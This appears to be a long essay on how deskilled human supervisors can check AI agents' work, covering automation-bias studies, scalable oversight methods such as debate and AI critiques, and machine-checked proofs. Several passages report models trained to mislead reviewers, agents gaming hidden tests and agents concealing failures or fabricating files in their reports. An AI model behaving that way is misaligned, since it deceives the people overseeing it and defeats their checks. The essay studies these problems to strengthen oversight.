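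Comparing an answer with its source can work well. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people vetted AI answers that contained known errors. Those who saw relevant passages from the source document judged about as well as those who had the whole document, but faster. A third group, who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer, were also quick, but they relied on the explanation too much and were less accurate.

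Claims that only an expert can check may get the least scrutiny. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, in which students and staff at a German university worked on four maths problems with ChatGPT available. On the hardest problem, 47.8% gave a correct answer, and belief in the solutions exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Fewer people thought they could prove their solution than thought it was right. The pilot had 23 participants in its last round and no comparison group, so it can only illustrate the pattern.

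### Radiologists and wrong advice

Experiments with planted errors show how reviewers of different skill levels perform when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

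Eleven of the radiologists were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced and five were very experienced. The last group averaged more than 15 years, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly alone.

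*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made that comparison in a smaller experiment on brain scans. Nine readers examined 20 scans twice, once with an AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. The right-hand columns below give the share of these scans that readers rated as unremarkable, and each figure is based on 30 readings.

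| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the mammogram readers' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. The most experienced readers did better than the least experienced by about 26 percentage points when the suggestions were wrong, but an employer who looked only at overall results would hardly notice. If the AI were wrong on one mammogram in 20 and readers responded as they did here, the least experienced would be right 76.7% of the time and the most experienced 80.5%.

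The brain scans suggest that experience works partly through confidence. Without the AI, the least experienced readers cleared these scans as often as the most experienced did. They no longer did so when the AI contradicted them, so they could apparently reach the right answer but didn't know enough to stick to it. The numbers are small, and these scans don't show who is better at finding real aneurysms. Still, deskilling might weaken a supervisor in the same way, by making her less willing to back a judgment she can still make.

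Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than AI systems make in clinical use, and that the mammogram ratings had no consequences for patients. The frequent errors may have made readers more suspicious, while the low stakes may have made them less careful, so the exact figures will not carry over to a clinic. But if practising radiologists with long experience rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images correctly, one who had stopped reading mammograms years ago would probably have done no better under the same conditions.

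Automation bias can also lead people to miss problems that the machine doesn't flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small, and the test set contained unusually many AI errors. Supervisors may likewise be less likely to look for a problem that an agent hasn't flagged.

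People defer to other people as they do to AI. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A supervisor who distrusts computers may therefore still be misled by a confident human adviser.

### Advice from language models

A language model gives an argument along with its answer, unlike a mammogram category, which is a single value. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%,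 a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases with faulty recommendations by about 28 points.

According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so its errors had an effect even though participants didn't have to look at them. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

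Deferring to a model can still improve accuracy on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time, but physicians gained more from correct advice on questions they had first got wrong than they lost this way.

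In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people with no tutoring experience made better tutoring decisions overall than experienced tutors did, because they nearly always followed an AI that was right 80% of the time. The tutors sometimes rejected good advice, but they accepted fewer of its errors. Novices look preferable if a firm wants the best average decision, but a supervisor's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. A former accountant who has lost confidence along with her skill may defer to the agent as the novices did. If she is still confident, she may disagree with it more often without being right more often.

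Experts can miss many errors even when they know their task is to verify. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the sound ratings. That gives a sensitivity index of about 1.1, compared with 2.1 for the hypothetical accountant with the same false-alarm rate. They caught fewer omissions (40%) than false reports (51%), as one would expect if omissions are harder to check.

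Medical students who have not yet seen patients are close to the never-skilled case. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 students multiple-choice diagnostic questions with no AI, with correct AI explanations or with plausible but misleading ones. The misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that students given misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. A supervisor in the same position could not judge from her own confidence when to ask for help.

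For law, the nearest evidence comes from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which tests reasoning and requires no legal knowledge. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with one of four kinds of AI support. Explanations from a language model worked best, raising accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Even so, people recovered from only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check them. Legal work may well be harder to check, because a practising lawyer often has to know about a statute or precedent that the explanation leaves out.

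In programming, comparisons by experience rely on self-reports. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed people who build software by instructing an AI. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it. Non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking, and they were also the most likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that scientists with less than about four years of programming experience trusted the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience trusted themselves more. These answers show who tries to check and who feels able to, but they don't measure how many errors anyone catches.

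### What reviewers look at instead

When reviewers can't check work directly, or checking would take too long, they look for signs that usually accompany good work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 13 of whom had seven or more years of programming experience. Some read every line the agent wrote. Many used shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, accepting code because it passed its tests, or skimming the summary for anything odd.

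In unfamiliar areas, experienced developers could be in much the same position as novices. One reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and then shipped it. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. The interviews didn't measure how many faults people miss when they review. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at one large technology company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to check.

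A sign that work is correct is useful only if it appears less often on faulty work than on sound work. Fluent writing used to be a reasonably good sign, because people who didn't understand a subject often wrote about it badly. A language model writes fluently whether or not its work is correct, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's style as a sign of accuracy.

Citations are more informative, but they can mislead too. In the experiment with 46 physicians, participants adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% otherwise. But physicians who had answered correctly and then received wrong advice kept their own answer only 35% of the time when a citation supported the advice, compared with 92% otherwise. Part of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty between the questions with and without support.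 A source can support a wrong answer if, for instance, it is out of date or concerns a different kind of patient. A deskilled supervisor can open the source to check what it says, but deciding whether it applies takes expertise.

Seeing the model's reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's biased answers and then its reasoning. The reasoning did not reduce the harm, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of the effect.

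A sign can also lose its value because developers train models to produce it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but reviewers with three to ten minutes per item accepted more of their wrong answers. Those models are now old, and developers now make much more use of rewards that a computer can calculate, such as whether code passes its tests.

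Such rewards don't depend on what a reviewer finds convincing, but what the tests cover becomes important. *Building to the Test* (2026) examined agents that had to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. The 222 hidden tests ran on a demonstration application that used the library, and the agents learned the names of the tests they had failed. According to the subtitle, the agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested". A supervisor who sees 222 passed tests knows that the demonstration works, but she still has to find out whether the library works elsewhere.

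Human approval may still shape agents, because developers also learn from how users respond. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as success, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

Reading the agent's own report is the easiest substitute for checking its work, but omissions are the hardest problem to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures when something blocked their work, for example by giving unsupported results, replacing a source they could not reach, or fabricating files. A supervisor can find such gaps by comparing the report with the raw log of the agent's actions, but not by reading the report alone. If an invoice agent cannot open the contractor's description of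 the job and books the roof as a repair anyway, its report may be accurate in every statement but omit that the agent never read the description.

### The tax treatment of the roof

The entry for the roofing invoice contains several claims, and the former accountant can still check most of them.

| Claim | How to check it | Can she still do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill is for 18,000 euros | Compare with the invoice | Yes |
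| The sales tax is right | Look up the current rate and recompute | Yes |
| The yearly deduction is right, if the firm must spread the cost | Recompute | Yes, once someone has settled the category and the period |
| The job was a repair | Expertise, using the contractor's description | Only in clear cases |
| The firm has claimed every relief it could | Expertise | Probably not |

The checks she can do most reliably will not catch the costliest error, which is putting the job in the wrong category. Suppose the job was an improvement and the law spreads its cost evenly over 20 years. The firm should then deduct 900 euros this year, but the agent has deducted 18,000. Anyone who knows the category is wrong can calculate the difference, but she can't tell from the figures alone that it is wrong, and a tax audit would come too late to serve as a test.

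She can settle part of the question by comparing the facts of the job with the tax authority's current guidance, which will probably list what separates a repair from an improvement. She can get those facts from the contractor's description or by telephone. If the guidance treats better insulation as an improvement and the contractor fitted insulated panels, the work was an improvement. She should read the guidance even if she remembers the rule, since it may have changed. She also has to take the facts from the contractor, because the agent's explanation that the work "restored the roof to its original condition", even if well written, is the claim she is trying to check.

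Other cases will remain unclear, such as when the contractor replaced half the roof with a better material because nobody makes the old one any more. The guidance may not cover that, and deciding it takes someone who handles such cases regularly. But the former accountant knows that repairs and improvements are treated differently, so she is more likely than a successor who never prepared a tax entry to stop at the word "repair" and ask.

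That advantage shrinks when the agent leaves something out. If the government introduced a tax credit for insulating commercial buildings after she stopped preparing entries, and the agent did not claim it, no document in the file will conflict with the entry. To notice the omission, she would have to know about the credit already or have a reason to look for one.

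## Checking whether the work is correct, with help

The former accountant can check most of the roofing entry herself, but she can't reliably tell a repair from an improvement. An AI system might help her with that. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. The person still has to decide something, usually a smaller question than the original one, such as whether a particular objection is valid or which of two arguments is better. A deskilled supervisor can use a method only if she can still answer that smaller question.

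### Sandwiching

These methods are hard to test, because if nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether the method succeeded. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts work with the AI however they like, without help from the experts or their writing, until they are satisfied with the results. The experts then grade the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

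*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who describe the software they want and let an AI write it. A method does well if non-expert supervision produces a result close to that of expert supervision. A firm could run the same test on the former accountant, with a practising accountant as the expert.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants got help through an ordinary chat with a language model, and the researchers checked their answers to multiple-choice questions against known answers instead of using expert graders. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others covered a story of about 5,000 words, which participants couldn't read in the five minutes they had for each question.

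| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Group vote of people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, but well below the experts. Only four people did each task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each group, who scored 84% on the exam questions or 89% on the story questions without help, because sandwiching requires participants who lack the skill. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A supervisor rarely gets such feedback. Even with this feedback, participants were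 often overconfident. When the group vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong 19% of the time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and found that people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer an exam question correctly. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it should work less well as models improve. It also requires people to recognise which answers they know, and a former accountant may be confident about a tax rule that has since changed.

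### Objections written by an AI

An AI critic can also read the agent's finished work and list possible flaws, and the supervisor then decides which are real. This method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, as is often true of bugs in a program.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI with summaries of short texts. Reviewers looked for flaws in each summary, and some also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In a stricter test, the researchers asked the writers of some summaries to hide a flaw in them. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% of the time without them.

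Reviewers could have got this result by accepting every criticism they saw, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 71% of the objections from reviewers with help and 73% from reviewers without it, so the help barely made reviewers less selective. But reviewers with help raised more objections, so the number of mistaken ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Every summary here contained a flaw, so the comparison doesn't show how often the criticisms would lead someone to reject sound work.

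Most of the model's criticisms were about something missing from the summary. Such criticisms could help a reviewer catch omissions that an unaided reviewer tends to miss. For example, if the former accountant read about the tax credit for insulation in a criticism, they could look up its conditions.

How much skill she needs to check an objection depends on what it refers to. If the critic writes that the contractor fitted insulated panels and that the tax authority's guidance counts those as an improvement, she can confirm both points by reading two documents. But if it writes that the work "substantially enhanced the building", she has to make the same judgment she could not make before. The reviewers in the experiment had the easier kind of task, since they could settle most disputes by reading the text in front of them.

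A critic model's report of a flaw is stronger evidence than its failure to report one. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from poor ones with how well they could explain what was wrong, and found signs that models recognized some flaws they didn't describe. Current models are far more capable, so the 2022 hit rates are out of date, but the work they review is also harder to find flaws in. A critic built on the same model as the agent may also share the agent's mistaken idea of a repair.

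### Debate

A supervisor who can't assess an objection might at least compare it with a reply. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, while a person judges who is right. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage even if the judge knows little about the subject.

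Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea at New York University with people as debaters, to stand in for more capable AI systems of the future. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The procedure had four steps:

1. The judge read the question and two possible answers, and gave a probability for each.
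2. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.
3. The judge commented or asked questions, and the debaters replied in turn.
4. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either continued or stopped.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who gave the right answer 80% lost about 0.3 points, and one who gave it 1% lost 6.6, so being confidently wrong carried a large penalty.

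For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser. Of the debates that judges got wrong, a third ended too soon, for instance immediately after the judge had changed their mind, and in 46% the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A debate judge therefore needs patience and a skilled honest debater. These judges came from the same pool as the debaters, which included 12 members of the university's debating team, so they were probably better at following arguments than most supervisors. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the advantage disappeared (78% with debate and 80% with one adviser).

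Two studies from 2024 tested when debate between language models works. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text hidden from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. Recchia and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues found the reverse with a single adviser, because judges agreed more with a stronger adviser even when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, but it did help when the supervised model had itself chosen a wrong answer. Because the judges were AI systems, that study is only indirect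 evidence about people.

In newer experiments, AI debaters argue before ordinary people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each debater in these experiments was an instance of Claude Opus 4.5 and had three turns of up to 100 words.

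| Subject of the debate | Judges' accuracy after one adviser | Judges' accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, with GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims | 60.0% (61.4% before) | 70.1% (63.2% before) |
| Little-known technologies | 48.8% (51.3% before) | 57.6% (41.3% before) |

Debate beat the single adviser in three of the four comparisons. In the COVID-19 experiment, the single adviser also tended to make people more confident regardless of whether they were right. In the last row, the judges who saw a debate started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so some of their gain may have come from reconsidering a wrong first answer. Their final score of 57.6%, in a group of about 90 people, is not clearly better than guessing. They also lacked the certified quotations that the judges of the story debates could rely on.

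Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' separate verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. A firm with three deskilled supervisors might therefore do better by collecting their votes before they talk.

Most of these comparisons use an adviser that is wrong half the time, and a firm is unlikely to deploy an agent that bad. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic adviser with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Alone, they were right 55% of the time. The model they consulted was right on 75% of the questions, and they knew it was usually right. After talking to it, people were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had first read the model's arguments for both answers,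 so neither group beat the model. People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

This last result matters more to a supervisor than average accuracy. Of the 200 invoices from earlier, 10 contain errors. A supervisor who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the errors. If debate made her 84% accurate on sound and faulty invoices alike, she would be right less often and would wrongly reject about 30 sound ones, but she would catch about eight of the errors. Her judgments would be useful if a practising accountant looked at the 38 or so she rejected before anyone changed them, but they would be a poor basis for the final decision.

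### What a judge can tell about rival experts

The debate judge's difficulty is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to a debate between two copies of one AI model.

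| Goldman's evidence | What it tells the judge of an AI debate |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The judge sees all of them |
| Agreement from other experts | Little, if the others are similar models |
| Ratings by experts on expertise, including credentials | Nothing, because both copies have the same ratings |
| Interests and biases | Nothing, because each copy has to defend its assigned side |
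| Track records | Nothing, because both copies have the same record |

A patient choosing between two doctors could use all five. The judge of this debate has only the arguments, which are hard for a novice to assess. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't determine, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check. For someone who never learned tax accounting, "The invoice mentions insulated panels" is exoteric, but "A change of material normally makes the work an improvement" is esoteric. In the story debates, the quotations let judges check part of the dispute for themselves, which probably explains much of their success.

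A judge who can't assess the statements can still watch how the argument goes. If one side answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman considers this a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that the first knows more. He calls this indirect justification, because the judge infers who is the better expert instead of following the reasoning to its conclusion. He warns that quick and smooth replies are poor signs, since a skilled debater or well-coached witness can produce them without knowing more. The same warning applies to language models, which are fluent on either side of a question.

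A debater's expressed confidence is no better. A model's confidence can be informative when the model has no side to defend. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI fact-checker was right more often when it was more confident. But *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes overconfidence even in models that debate copies of themselves, where the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%.

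Agreement among experts can seem reassuring without adding any evidence. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose two advisers, X and Y, both say that the roof job was a repair. The strength of their combined evidence is

P(X says repair | repair) / P(X says repair | not repair) × P(Y says repair | X says repair, and repair) / P(Y says repair | X says repair, but not repair)

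If X labels 80% of real repairs and 20% of improvements as "repair", the first fraction is 4, and a supervisor who began undecided should be 80% sure that she is looking at a repair. If Y is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the second fraction is also 4, and she should be about 94% sure. But if Y would agree with X 95% of the time whether or not X is right, the second fraction is 1, and she should remain at 80%. The developer who felt safer when two agents agreed was justified only if one agent would sometimes have caught the other's mistake.

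Interests matter when a judge compares different products. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A firm might keep this in mind if the company that sells its agent also sells the AI that reviews the agent's work.

Track records may be the best evidence, according to Goldman, because a statement that only experts can check (esoteric) can later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether the prediction was right. An agent likewise builds up a record as tax auditors confirm or reject its entries, and the supervisor can count the results without any accounting skill. However, audits come late and cover few entries. She can also use the record only to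 decide how far to trust the agent in general, which is little help in judging how it handled an unusual roof expense.

Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes have good reason to prefer one expert, but that their situation is often daunting. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* takes the more pessimistic position that judging the experts' reliability is unlikely to regularly take a novice from doubt to a better justified view. A deskilled accountant is better placed than Goldman's novice because she can assess the truth of more of the statements in the debate. Her advantage depends on how much of her knowledge is still correct.

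### Smaller checks

A supervisor can judge an argument one piece at a time. Someone divides the task into questions with short answers, the supervisor answers each, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a verdict.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tests this on a legal task. A court may enter a default judgment when the defendant fails to respond, but only if the plaintiff's papers meet certain requirements. Participants saw the requirements for each case and marked each one satisfied or not satisfied. Some also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with citations to the case file. In this design, the reviewer's remaining work is mostly reading, for example to check whether a document contains what the requirement demands. After ten minutes, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. That default would be dangerous in an office,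 because any requirement a busy supervisor had no time to check would pass.

Dividing the task still requires expertise, because someone has to write the list of questions. If the list omits unclaimed tax credits, a supervisor can answer every question correctly and still approve an entry that costs the firm money. An expert can write one good list for many similar cases. For an unusual case, the firm might ask an AI to write the list, but then the supervisor has to judge whether it is complete.

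Recchia and colleagues tested lists of this kind in their other experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%.

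In the first wave of 67 participants, accuracy was slightly but statistically significantly lower with the list (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for each correct answer and relaxed the rules on research time. The quality of the lists may partly explain the failure, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who worked without any AI did about as well (73%), and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment.

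The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An explanation of a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have counted each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion. Similarly, if the supervisor confirms the date, amount, supplier's name and sales tax in the roofing entry, she may feel surer that the job was a repair, although none of these facts is evidence either way.

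### Specialists who can each rule something out

Sometimes nobody available can give the right answer, but several people can each rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial knowledge to measure an AI's accuracy.

Suppose each question has K possible answers and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. The researchers show a question to one specialist, who says whether the correct answer lies in their field. A "no" rules out that specialist's option, so the AI was wrong if it chose that option, but may have been right or wrong if it chose another.

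The AI's error rate follows from how often the specialists rule out its answer. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options. If the specialists' "no" is equally likely to fall on any of these, it hits the AI's choice once in K − 1 times. So

error rate = (K − 1) × share of answers ruled out

With four options, if the specialists rule out the AI's answer on 10% of questions, its estimated error rate is 30%. This estimate needs many more questions than one based on full answers, because ruling out one option misses most errors. It will be inaccurate if the excluded options are not random, for instance if the AI's mistakes cluster in a field whose specialist seldom sees the questions.

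The method measures how good the agent is overall, so it would not tell the former accountant whether the roofing entry is right. To check a single entry, she would have to ask several people. Suppose the entry could be a repair, an improvement, a new building, or an expense for the firm's landlord. A property manager could rule out the landlord by reading the lease, and a building engineer could rule out a new building, both without any tax knowledge. To choose between the other two, the firm still needs somebody who deals with such cases regularly. Each specialist uses domain skill, but only the part they practise in their own job, which is least likely to fade.

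### A proof that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can take over much more of the checking. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can verify every step. If the program accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, so nobody has to read the steps, however many there are.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For the permanent, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies the numbers picked, and adds up the products for every way of picking. The determinant is calculated the same way, except that half the products get a minus sign. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026)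 works out both for the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, getting a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

Computers can find the determinant quickly, even for a large table. According to the theorem, there is no similarly fast way to find the permanent using only addition and multiplication. As the table grows, the number of these operations needed eventually exceeds any fixed power of the table's width.

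Anthropic's paper has 70 pages, and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Lean settles whether the steps are valid. It can't settle whether the theorem in the Lean files is the theorem in the paper. As 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, points out, a premise could be missing or a definition could differ, and a person has to read the formal statement to find out. These hypothetical slips show what that reader would be looking for:

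| Part of the statement | Possible slip | Would Lean reject the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The permanent | Includes the minus signs, so it is really the determinant | Yes, because the theorem would be false |
| The permitted operations | Leaves out multiplication | No, the theorem would be true but trivial |
| "Any fixed power" | Considers only the square of the width | No, the theorem would be true but much weaker |
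| The premises | Adds a condition that nothing can meet | No, the theorem would be true but empty |

Lean catches mistakes that make the statement false, because a false statement has no valid proof. The dangerous mistakes leave the statement true but weaker than its readers believe.

Some of these checks take little skill. A reviewer can test the definition of the permanent by applying it to Gil's table and seeing whether the result is 450. Checking the permitted operations requires reading Lean and knowing what researchers in the field mean by a computation. A graduate student in the field could probably do this, though the student could not have found the proof.

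A reviewer who knows less might also raise false alarms. In some number systems, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A proof that covers those systems has to use a different formula for them, as 凤凰网 explains, and a reviewer who didn't know this might think the change was a mistake.

A second formal version helps if its errors are at least partly independent of the first's. OpenAI's proof, formalized in about 440,000 lines of Lean, reached the same conclusion by a different route. If the two companies wrote their formal statements separately, someone comparing them would miss a mistake only if it appeared in both. By Goldman's argument, the comparison is worth less if both models learned the same misleading habit from the same textbooks.

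Even a reader who has the right statement can misunderstand what it implies. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) lists as a common mistake the belief that the theorem also settles P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The theorem covers only adding and multiplying, but ordinary computers can also manipulate the individual 0s and 1s of a number, which gives them more ways to find a shortcut. A manager who reported that the computer had verified a solution to P versus NP would be wrong, even though every line of the proof is valid.

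No proof checker can decide whether the roof job was a repair, since nobody has defined "repair" precisely enough. But the firm could use one for the software that pays its bills. Suppose an agent writes a payment program along with a machine-checked proof that it never pays the same invoice twice. The formal statement treats two invoices as the same if they have the same supplier and number. The roofer hasn't been paid yet, so he sends his bill again under a new number. The program pays both, and the firm overpays by 18,000 euros even though the proof is valid.

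To prevent this, someone has to read the definition of "the same invoice" and know that suppliers sometimes reissue a bill under a new number. The former accountant would need a programmer to explain the definition, or a reliable translation of it into plain English. After that, she might well see the problem sooner than the programmer, because she has probably dealt with reissued invoices before.

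## Checking whether a written policy was followed

In a compliance check, the supervisor compares the agent's work with a standing written rule. (Limits that a manager sets for a single task fall under authorization.) The former accountant can see whether the firm obtained two quotes for its roof without knowing what a roof should cost, so this judgment looks likely to survive deskilling. How well it survives depends on how much the rule leaves for her to work out.

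To check whether a policy was followed, the supervisor finds the rule that applies, classifies the facts in the rule's terms, and compares them with the rule. Suppose the firm's purchasing policy contains both of these rules when the roofer's bill for 18,000 euros arrives.

| Step | "Obtain two quotes above 5,000 euros" | "Pay a reasonable price for specialist work" |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rule | Look at the amount | Decide whether roofing of this kind is specialist work |
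| Classify the facts | Identify the quotes for this job | Work out what such a job normally costs |
| Compare | Count them | Decide whether 18,000 euros is too far above that |

Unlike the two-quote rule, the reasonable-price rule requires knowledge of the roofing trade at every step. It is a written rule, but applying it is much the same as checking whether the work is correct.

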